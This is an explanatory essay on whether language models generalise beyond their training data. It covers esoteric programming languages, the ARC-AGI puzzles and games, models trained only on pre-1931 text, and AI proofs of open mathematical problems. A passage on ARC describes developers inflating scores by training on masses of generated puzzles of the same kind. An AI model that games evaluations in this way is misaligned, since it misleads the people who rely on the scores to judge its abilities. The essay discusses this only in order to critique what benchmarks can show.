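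The zeros for Whitespace are especially hard to interpret. Models often added ordinary text to their programs, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the interpreter ignores or rejects visible characters. It also lists three of the test problems as the example programs for Whitespace. If that list is accurate, a model could have scored above zero by copying the examples. None did, which suggests that producing output in the right format was a large part of the difficulty.

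### The same problems with tools

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) repeated the test in June under more realistic working conditions. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The models could now save files, run other programs and test their code any number of times. Each model had three submissions per problem, and each submission returned only the number of tests passed out of six.

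Two models took part in both studies. Each figure is out of 80, and the earlier ones are again from the best condition.

| Language | GPT-5.4, earlier | GPT-5.4, with tools | Kimi K2.5, earlier | Kimi K2.5, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 5 | 79 | 0 | 4 |
| Befunge-98 | 9 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 80 | 0 | 25 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 80 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 went from 16 problems out of 320 to 319. Claude Opus 4.6, which wasn't in the earlier study, solved 278.

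The strongest models mostly avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. Opus wrote its first few programs directly, but its 1,884-character program for adding two integers failed. It then wrote a Python program that tracked the memory cells and generated the Brainfuck code, which was 24,500 characters long and passed every test. Opus reused the Python code for later problems. Sharma and colleagues call this approach metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

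When models were banned from metaprogramming, which here means writing a program in another language to generate the Brainfuck code, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 to 29 and Opus's from 64 to 27. The ban also removed access to the command line, which may have made testing harder, so the loss of metaprogramming may not account for the whole drop. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it had to write its generators in JavaScript or Rust, so Python wasn't essential.

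Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the strategy on to weaker models. One group received written advice based on Opus's work. Another received the advice and working helper code, but no solutions.

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

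Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the method once they had the code but couldn't build it from a description, and Haiku could do neither.

Scores in familiar languages predicted these results poorly. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 scored 84.1% and 83.9% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, but 99.7% and 11.3% on the esoteric languages with tools. Kimi's result fits the coverage account well, since its skill in mainstream languages carried over poorly, but GPT-5.4's result is much harder to explain that way.

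### Three causes of failure

A model can fail in an unfamiliar language for at least three reasons. Its programming skill may not transfer, it may know too little about the language, or the programs may be too long or awkward to write without mistakes. The Python baseline can't separate these causes, because Python is both more familiar and easier to use, but other controls could.

| Possible cause | Control | Result if this is the main cause |
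|---|---|---|
| Skill doesn't transfer | Use an unfamiliar language that is easy to write, such as Python with all its keywords renamed | The model can explain the new rules but still can't solve the problems |
| Too little knowledge of the language | Ask what very short programs do, then provide a fuller manual and more practice | The model fails the questions at first, and its programs improve as it learns |
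| Length or awkwardness | Make a familiar language equally awkward, for example by allowing only a few Python commands | Accuracy falls there too |

Wu and colleagues came close to the first control by telling models that positions in a Python list start at 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 did worse under this rule, even though it is standard in some other languages and adds little length.

The length and awkwardness of Brainfuck programs seem to have caused many of GPT-5.4's and Opus's failures. Writing a generator removes most of the bookkeeping without changing the language. Haiku's failures need another explanation, because it solved only seven problems even with helper code that did much of the bookkeeping. A check like Wu and colleagues' could show whether Haiku had understood the rules of Brainfuck.

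Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty is not the main cause, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. But being good at hard mathematics doesn't make it easy to write thousands of Brainfuck symbols without an error. Sharma and Chopra accept that firm conclusions about the cause would require an artificial language whose complexity and frequency in training the experimenter could control.

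The results with tools don't settle the dispute between the structure and coverage accounts. A defender of the coverage account can say that GPT-5.4 turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one by writing Python. The model still had to get the rules of Brainfuck right in its Python code, but it may have learned many of them in training. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were new to the models, and they propose inventing a language that is. Researchers could also test a model that has never seen code on Python.

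Testing human programmers would provide a further control. One of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the manual and an interpreter. This is evidence that the manual was adequate, but the researchers didn't test anyone else. The researcher could also run each program while working on it, which the models in the first study couldn't do.

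A fairer comparison would give the same manual to skilled programmers who had never used these languages, and test some with a computer and others with only pen and paper. Few people could write 24,500 characters of Brainfuck by hand without a mistake, and a good programmer with a computer would probably write a generator too. If programmers did badly on paper and well with a computer, GPT-5.4's early failures would not be evidence that it lacks a skill people have.

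## The ARC puzzles, designed to be new to every model

The esoteric languages were rare in the models' training data but not absent, so a stricter test needs unpublished tasks. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, built such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), from hand-made visual puzzles, some of which he kept secret.

### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a high score at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may play well only because its programmers worked out how.

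He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and reach the same level on the same range of tasks, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

A test of this must use tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. Suppose an engineer studies an IQ test, works out the pattern behind its questions and writes a program that applies it. The program will answer new questions of the same kind, but the engineer did the reasoning. Chollet calls success on cases that neither the system nor its developer has encountered "developer-aware generalisation". He also wanted the test to be impossible to practise for, so he advised against tasks for which developers could generate new examples at will.

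### A puzzle to solve

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the input into the output and apply it to a new input. In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a small puzzle with the same rule, where R is a red square, B is a blue square and dots are empty squares.

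```
             Input        Output

Example 1    . . . . .    . . . . .
             R . . B .    . . R B .
             . . . . .    . . . . .
             . . . . .    . . . . .

Example 2    . . B . .    . . B . .
             . . . . .    . . R . .
             . . R . .    . . . . .
             . . . . .    . . . . .

Test         . . . . .
             . . . . .        ?
             B . . . R
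             . . . . .
```

In the answer, the third row is `B R . . .` and the others stay empty. The first example also fits the rule "red moves two squares right", but the second does not. In the test, red has to move three squares left, and neither that direction nor that distance appears in the examples.

Real puzzles can be as large as 30 by 30 squares and use up to ten colours, and they give about three examples on average. The solver must get every square right. Chollet tried to require only what people know from birth or soon after about objects, small numbers, simple geometry and goals. He made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them secret.

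### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests and publishes verified scores. The original test is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winning program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles. It tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) quotes the program's author as saying that it didn't seem to bring AGI any closer. That is right by Chollet's definition, because the author had supplied most of the program's knowledge.

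Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That year's contest winners reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains a network on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had included three-quarters of the public training puzzles in o3's training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives human scores of 97% and 98%.

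ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles harder, with several rules to apply in sequence or symbols to interpret. The foundation tested candidate puzzles on more than 400 people to make sure each one it kept was solvable. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version.

At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported a top contest score of 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30. These differences in cost matter under Chollet's definition, although money is only a rough measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

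By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2, 95.8%, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the fully secret puzzles with a system that ran offline.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does and how to win. Chollet suggested in 2019 that an interactive test would be better, because people often solve problems by trying out ideas.

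The score depends on how many actions the model takes to complete each level. If people need h actions and the model needs a, the model gets about (h/a)² for that level, so a model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. Later levels count for more. A model can complete every level and still score low, at about 8% if it takes 3.6 times as many actions as people.

People can solve 100% of the games, but that figure doesn't measure how well a typical player does. The foundation had ten people try each game and considered it for the test if at least two of them completed every level.

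When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.4, which solved nearly all the esoteric programming problems once it had tools, scored 0.2%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

That score comes from a set-up called the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. In the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, the model scored 62.7%. The runs cost about $19,000 and $26,000, or roughly $340 and $470 per game if they covered all 55 games in the set. The foundation paid its human testers about $15 per game, plus $5 for each game they solved.

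By late November GPT-6.2 had reached 100% with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard set-up, 81.2%, according to Faisal.

### Evidence that models adapt to each puzzle

Models can't have memorised the answers to unpublished puzzles. The dispute is over whether models work out each new rule or rely on practice with many similar puzzles.

CompressARC, a network described by ARC Prize, solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles without pretraining. It has only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains only on that puzzle's examples, looking for the shortest description of the puzzle, much as in the compression view of understanding. It carries over nothing from other puzzles, so having trained on similar ones can't explain its success. However, its designers gave it an inductive bias that suits the puzzles, and 20% is no more than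 the hand-written search achieved in 2020.

The behaviour of larger models also looks like adaptation. GPT-6 Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system whose agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed and rejected rules in files. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games, but one of the submissions used weights from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, so the system as a whole had some preparation.

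### Training for the format

The foundation thinks that practice inflated scores on the first two versions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how this could happen. A developer has a model write and solve new puzzles, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough that any secret puzzle is similar to one in the training data. Chollet wanted to rule out this kind of practice in 2019, so he avoided generating puzzles with a program, but language models can now write new ones.

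There is little direct evidence of overfitting. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or give the colours, so the model had already learned the format. It could have picked up the colours from the web without any targeted training, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether the overfitting was intentional and doesn't know how much it helped.

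shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, makes a broader claim, that developers no longer need any test items, because a description of the distribution is enough to train for it. They can pay people to create suitable data or have language models adapt existing data. On this view any fixed test will soon be beaten, unless its distribution keeps changing unpredictably. But shash42 also thinks that models do generalise to many requests outside their training data, especially ones that combine familiar kinds of task, and regards generalisation as a matter of degree.

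### What a secret test set controls for

Keeping the puzzles secret prevents models from recalling answers and developers from coding solutions to particular puzzles, but developers can still train models on puzzles of the same kind. If the secret puzzles come from the same distribution as the public ones, a good score shows only that the model generalises within that distribution. Olmo 3's improvement on the untrained half of a reasoning test was also generalisation within a distribution.

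Some of the test puzzles are also kept more secret than others. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which could leak because ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the companies' servers. Contest entries run offline on a separate set, so a leak is less likely to have inflated Chen's score of 91.25% than GPT-6.2's 95.8%.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 of the 135 games and deliberately made the secret ones different from them. It also had a check for games that were too alike. Two games probably had too much in common if one program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

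These measures make the public games less useful for practice, but developers can still invent thousands of other games with hidden rules and no instructions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this domain-specific overfitting and says the official leaderboard is meant to discount it. Discounting it is difficult when companies don't disclose their training data.

Even a score achieved without such practice might have limited significance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict success at other tasks.

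### High scores on one version, low scores on the next

ARC Prize's results for 2026 include several models that did well on the first two versions but badly on the third.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
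| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The coverage account predicts such gaps if the models had practised on grid puzzles but not on unexplained games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* also found that these two earlier models, which both scored below 0.5%, sometimes mistook a new game for one from their training.

On the structure account, an ability to work out rules should carry over, so the low scores need another explanation. One possibility is that the games require additional skills, such as exploring, remembering and choosing a goal. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are almost level on the first two versions but 70 points apart on the third, so whatever ARC-AGI-2 measures, it isn't enough for ARC-AGI-3. (The results don't state which set-up each model used, which may account for some of the difference.)

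The set-up can also hide what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of GPT-5.6's low score to the official test software, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning. When that reasoning was kept and long histories were condensed, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings of this kind as fair, but not software custom-made for the test.

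Custom software can make a model look more adaptable than it is. Researchers at Duke University used three public games to build a system around Claude Opus 4.6, and the foundation then tested it on other games. With the system, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one of these games but stayed at 0% on another. The model could evidently play the game it scored well on once it had a suitable strategy, but people had supplied part of that strategy.

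GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on the games in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September even without the adapter. Training on thousands of invented games could have produced that jump, and so could a general improvement in exploring and planning. Even in November, Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.6% on the games despite doing very well on the older puzzles.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can come up with new ideas. As long as the set-up lets models remember what they have already tried, the first scores will be more informative than later ones, because developers will have had less time to train for the format.

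## Language models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained language models only on text written before a chosen date, called the cutoff, and tested them on what came afterwards. A model trained on nothing written after 1930 can't have been trained on anything invented later, whereas developers can prepare a model for a secret test by training it on thousands of similar games.

The most useful test cases have no close counterpart before the cutoff, such as computer programming or a new theory in physics. A later date alone doesn't put something out of distribution, because a bread recipe from 1950 could easily have appeared in 1920.

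### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. It was the largest model of its kind that they knew of. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

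The language model talkie has a "modern twin", which was trained on text from the web with the same architecture and amount of computation. If both models fail at a task, the task may be too hard for any model of that size. If only talkie fails, the cause is probably its training data.

Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, on average. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap on knowledge questions. The two models do about equally well at basic language understanding and arithmetic.

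### Learning Python from examples

The esoteric programming languages were rare in the training data of modern models, but for talkie even Python and the digital computer are new. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of old-text and web-text models on HumanEval, a set of problems that each require writing a short Python function. Each prompt included other Python functions, chosen at random, as examples. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct.

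This is a lenient standard. If a model has probability p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

which is 63% for p = 1% and still nearly 10% for p = 0.1%.

Even so, the old-text models scored far below their twins. Their scores rose slowly but steadily with more training computation. All their correct programs were either simple one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

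The most interesting success involves a cipher. The prompt contains a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model has to write the function that decodes it. If we number the letters from 0 for a to 25 for z, the two functions are:

- encode: (n + 5) mod 26
- decode: (n − 5) mod 26

Here "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so a follows z. The letter y is number 24, and 24 + 5 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 3, so y becomes d. Decoding d gives 3 − 5 = −2, and Python gives the remainder as 24, which is y again. The program from talkie was the encoding function with one character changed, from plus to minus.

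Levine and colleagues think this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". The model changed the right character in a notation that was new to it, which supports their reading. Books from before 1931 explain ciphers and algebra, so the model could have learned from them that subtraction undoes addition and applied this to code. That would be the kind of transfer the structure account predicts.

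But the model may only have copied the nearest function and replaced a symbol with its usual partner. Plus and minus signs occur together in arithmetic books, and a model with 100 attempts can make many wrong edits and still succeed. The edit also happened to suit the programming language. In C, the remainder of −2 is −2, so the same edit would decode d as an underscore.

Two tests would help decide between these readings. One is to count how often the model makes the same edit when the prompt asks for a second encoder. The other is to use a function whose inverse needs more than a change of sign. Suppose the encoder multiplies by 3 and then adds 5, so that 2 becomes 11. The decoder has to subtract 5 and then divide by 3 to get back to 2. A model that only swapped each operation for its opposite would calculate 11/3 − 5, or about −1.3.

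The twin's web data already included code, so its much higher score doesn't show that it is better at learning from examples. A fairer comparison would give both models examples in an invented notation that resembles neither code nor anything in old books.

### Leaks from the future

These experiments depend on keeping later text out of the training data, which is difficult. An early version of talkie with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. The full model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a modern document has the wrong date in a catalogue, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. The developers filtered the documents for phrases that were too modern, but the filter missed some.

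*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. The model gave correct information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The paper traces these two leaks to the catalogue, which sometimes dated a journal by the year its first volume appeared, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

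To compare leakage across models, Luo and colleagues asked each one questions about 1,744 historical events. They used a modern model to judge whether each answer contained correct information that was not in the question. The table shows results for the chat versions of talkie and TypewriterLM, and for GPT-1900, a smaller model by Michael Hla.

| Model | Cutoff | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after the cutoff |
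|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures in the last column may understate leakage, because a model that can't recall most events from its own period would also fail to recall most of the leaked ones. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives about 1.6% for talkie and GPT-1900 and 3% for TypewriterLM. These figures are based on fewer than ten events per model, so we can't conclude that one leaks more than another. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become more of a problem as these models grow.

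Another check measures how surprising later events are under a model. If the model gives probability p to a description n bytes long (roughly n characters), the surprise is −log₂(p)/n bits per byte. Levine and colleagues calculated this for nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. For talkie, average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

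*Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model, points out that such a rise in surprisal has to be compared with a control model's results, because descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict. Luo and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a modern model, as their control. Its surprisal stayed about level, while that of their old-text models rose around their cutoffs. The missing data therefore does seem to cause the rise, but an average over many events can't rule out a few leaks of later text into the training data.

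For the Python test, leaked text about computing matters more than leaked text about presidents. Luo and colleagues had to remove web addresses and fragments of web-page code from their scanned books, so computer notation can get into a collection of old text. A model could hardly learn to program from such scraps, but they weaken the claim that the notation is completely new to it.

### Scanning errors and modern teachers

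All of talkie's training data comes from paper, mostly through scanning software that makes many mistakes. One scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* turned the Emerald City into the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. So part of the gap between talkie and its twin comes from the quality of the text, not its age. Newer AI-based scanning software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

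Modern models also helped to turn talkie into a chatbot. The developers first trained it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its replies and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After the rating stage, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists like a web article. The version without this extra training is therefore safer for experiments on generalisation.

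Luo and colleagues took more care over fine-tuning. Every answer they used contains only words from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of common words such as "the". Modern models still helped write and select some of the questions.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a successor at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but don't appear to have done so by early December. They estimate they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT.

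### The same scenes in old and new prose

Old-text models also let researchers study a shift in both directions. HellaSwag is a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a description of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues removed the questions that needed knowledge from after 1800, which left scenes of activities such as cooking and fishing. They then had a modern model rewrite these scenes in the prose of the period, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

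| Model | Training text | Modern prose | Old prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

The rewritten set is smaller, with 2,048 questions instead of 5,362, so the two sets could differ in difficulty. But a harder set would have lowered every model's score. Instead, the modern models did worse on the old prose, and two of the three old-text models did better. (The small rise for talkie could be due to chance.)

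On the structure account, the wording should make little difference, because whether an ending is sensible doesn't depend on when the prose was written. On old prose, Qwen3-4B lost 12 of its 41 points above the 25% expected from guessing, or about 30%. Most of what it had learned carried over, but a substantial part depended on familiar wording.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models with a cutoff of 1918, cites earlier findings that language models do worse on text from after their training period and that making them larger doesn't by itself solve the problem. In those studies the facts changed along with the wording. The HellaSwag comparison better isolates the effect of wording because the scenes stay much the same.

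### The Einstein test

A much harder test is whether a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can make a discovery that scientists made later. Zhang (张, 2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915 and which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Hassabis thinks the test could show whether an AI system has general intelligence.

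A model with this cutoff would have Einstein's early work towards general relativity in its training data. Einstein published special relativity in 1905. In 1907 he argued that a person in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the lift is accelerating upwards. In 1911 he used this idea to predict that the sun bends passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. General relativity, the complete theory, gives about 1.7. Deriving this second figure would be much better evidence of a discovery than writing an essay in Einstein's style, because the model could copy only the first figure from its training data.

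To make the test fair, independent experts would have to choose the discovery without telling the developers in advance. They would also have to explain the problem without pointing to the facts that later proved important. The system should be free to ask for the result of any experiment that a scientist could have run at the time. It would pass if its theory was equivalent to the historical one, or better.

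Ranke-4B is a family of models with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. An experimenter could ask every model in such a family about the same discovery. On the coverage account, performance should jump when the discovery enters the training data. If performance rose well before then, and no later text had leaked into the training data, the models would be making progress from the earlier ideas alone.

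### A fragment of quantum theory

Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of the test with a cutoff of 1900. His project, Machina Mirabilis, uses GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights. He gave the model observations that the physics of 1900 couldn't explain and looked for signs of quantum theory or relativity in its answers.

One of these observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. According to Zhang, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy. But the model failed in most cases and tended to imitate the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

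Even the resemblance is weak evidence of discovery. Isaac Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century physics books discuss his theory. What was new in Einstein's proposal was that the energy of each packet is proportional to the light's frequency:

E = hf

where h is a constant. It follows that brighter light of the same colour frees more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy. A model that had found the idea should be able to draw this conclusion. And anyone who already knows the right theory can pick out a promising sentence from a large number of poor ones.

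Hla's prompts also contained part of the solution. For general relativity, they included the thought experiment with the lift, Einstein's starting point. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of the model that Hla trained with reinforcement learning to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for given observations. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and didn't know which of them would overturn their theories, so a success after such a hint shows only that the model can work out the remaining steps. If there were 1,000 plausible starting points and only one led to the new theory, naming it would save about ten yes-or-no questions' worth of searching.

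Leaks of later text create a similar problem. According to another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, so Hla also trained a version without it. Only that version could support a claim of rediscovery.

The failures are no more informative than the successes. GPT-1900 did only a little better than guessing on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, even when the questions were in old prose. A model that often fails at this won't derive a theory of gravity, whichever account of generalisation is right. Nearly all physicists in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, and that isn't evidence that they couldn't apply what they knew to new cases.

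A model of the same size trained on modern text would help here too, by showing whether a model that size could use general relativity to solve problems if its training data covered the theory.

A much larger model would be better still, but there may not be enough old text to train one. Even the trillion tokens that Levine and colleagues hope to collect would only bring a model to the level of those from late 2022, and a cutoff of 1911 would leave less text. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid this limit in *AInstein* by testing existing language models on landmark discoveries, restated as puzzles without the field's technical terms. These models are much stronger, but they may have been trained on accounts of the discoveries and could recognise them in other words.

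### Whether models can reach new axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks size is not the main obstacle. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a letter by Einstein that describes discovery as a cycle in which a scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences and checks those against experience.

Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. Peirce's own illustration uses a bag of beans.

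- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so they are white.
- Induction: these beans are from the bag and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction: all the beans in the bag are white, and these beans are white, so perhaps they are from the bag.

Abduction gives a possible explanation of a fact, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Scientific discovery also requires the explanation to be new.

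Zahavy argues that Einstein couldn't have deduced his axioms, because deduction starts from axioms, and that there was too little data to reach them by induction. One of the few known discrepancies was that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's law implied. So Einstein must have used abduction. Language models are good at induction and are becoming good at deduction, but in Zahavy's view their structure doesn't allow abduction. He suggests that they need models of the physical world that draw on more than text.

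The first half of this argument, about how Einstein worked, overlooks how much information he had from existing theory, even though he had little experimental data. In Newton's law, gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas in special relativity no influence travels faster than light. That conflict can be found by deduction. A new theory also had to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak, which rules out most candidates. A system that proposed many theories and tested them against such constraints might make considerable progress without a separate faculty for jumping to new theories.

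The second half of Zahavy's claim, that language models can't make the jump, needs separate evidence. Like the sceptic's premise that networks lack understanding, it can't rest only on the fact that models had not yet done it. AI systems have since made important mathematical discoveries, but these don't directly refute Zahavy, because a proof usually starts from accepted axioms.

Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone supplied them. An experimenter could therefore test his claim by giving the same old-text model the problem of gravity twice, once with the assumptions and once without. Success only with the assumptions would support his claim, and success without them would refute it. If the model failed both times, its inability to make the jump to the assumptions could not be the whole explanation. Hla's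 model had one of the main assumptions, in the form of the lift, and still failed to produce general relativity.

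## AI proofs of open mathematical problems

An Einstein test works only if later text stays out of the training data. An unsolved mathematical problem needs no such filtering because nobody has written the answer down, so a model that solves one can't be recalling the whole solution.

Lists of open problems include some that have already been solved. A website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were already years old (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A model could "solve" such a problem by recalling an obscure paper, though this is much less likely for famous problems, such as the two discussed here. Even a new answer can come from familiar methods, so we also need to know how new the methods were.

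### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

A finer grid gives more pairs of points 1 unit apart. On a grid of whole-number points, 12 points lie exactly 5 units from (0, 0), including (5, 0), (4, 3) and (3, 4). If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those 12 points are 1 unit away. Every point far from the edge then has 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. Using a distance of √1105 instead of 5 gives each point 32 partners, but the grid must be larger for most points to have all of them. Because of this trade-off, the number of partners per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

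In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by proving that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This matters only for enormous arrangements, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹, so testing small arrangements on a computer would not have revealed the counterexamples. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing this general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

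*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof. We can treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored in this number system, for example 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies 1 unit from 0. Each further prime that factors this way multiplies the number of points 1 unit from 0.

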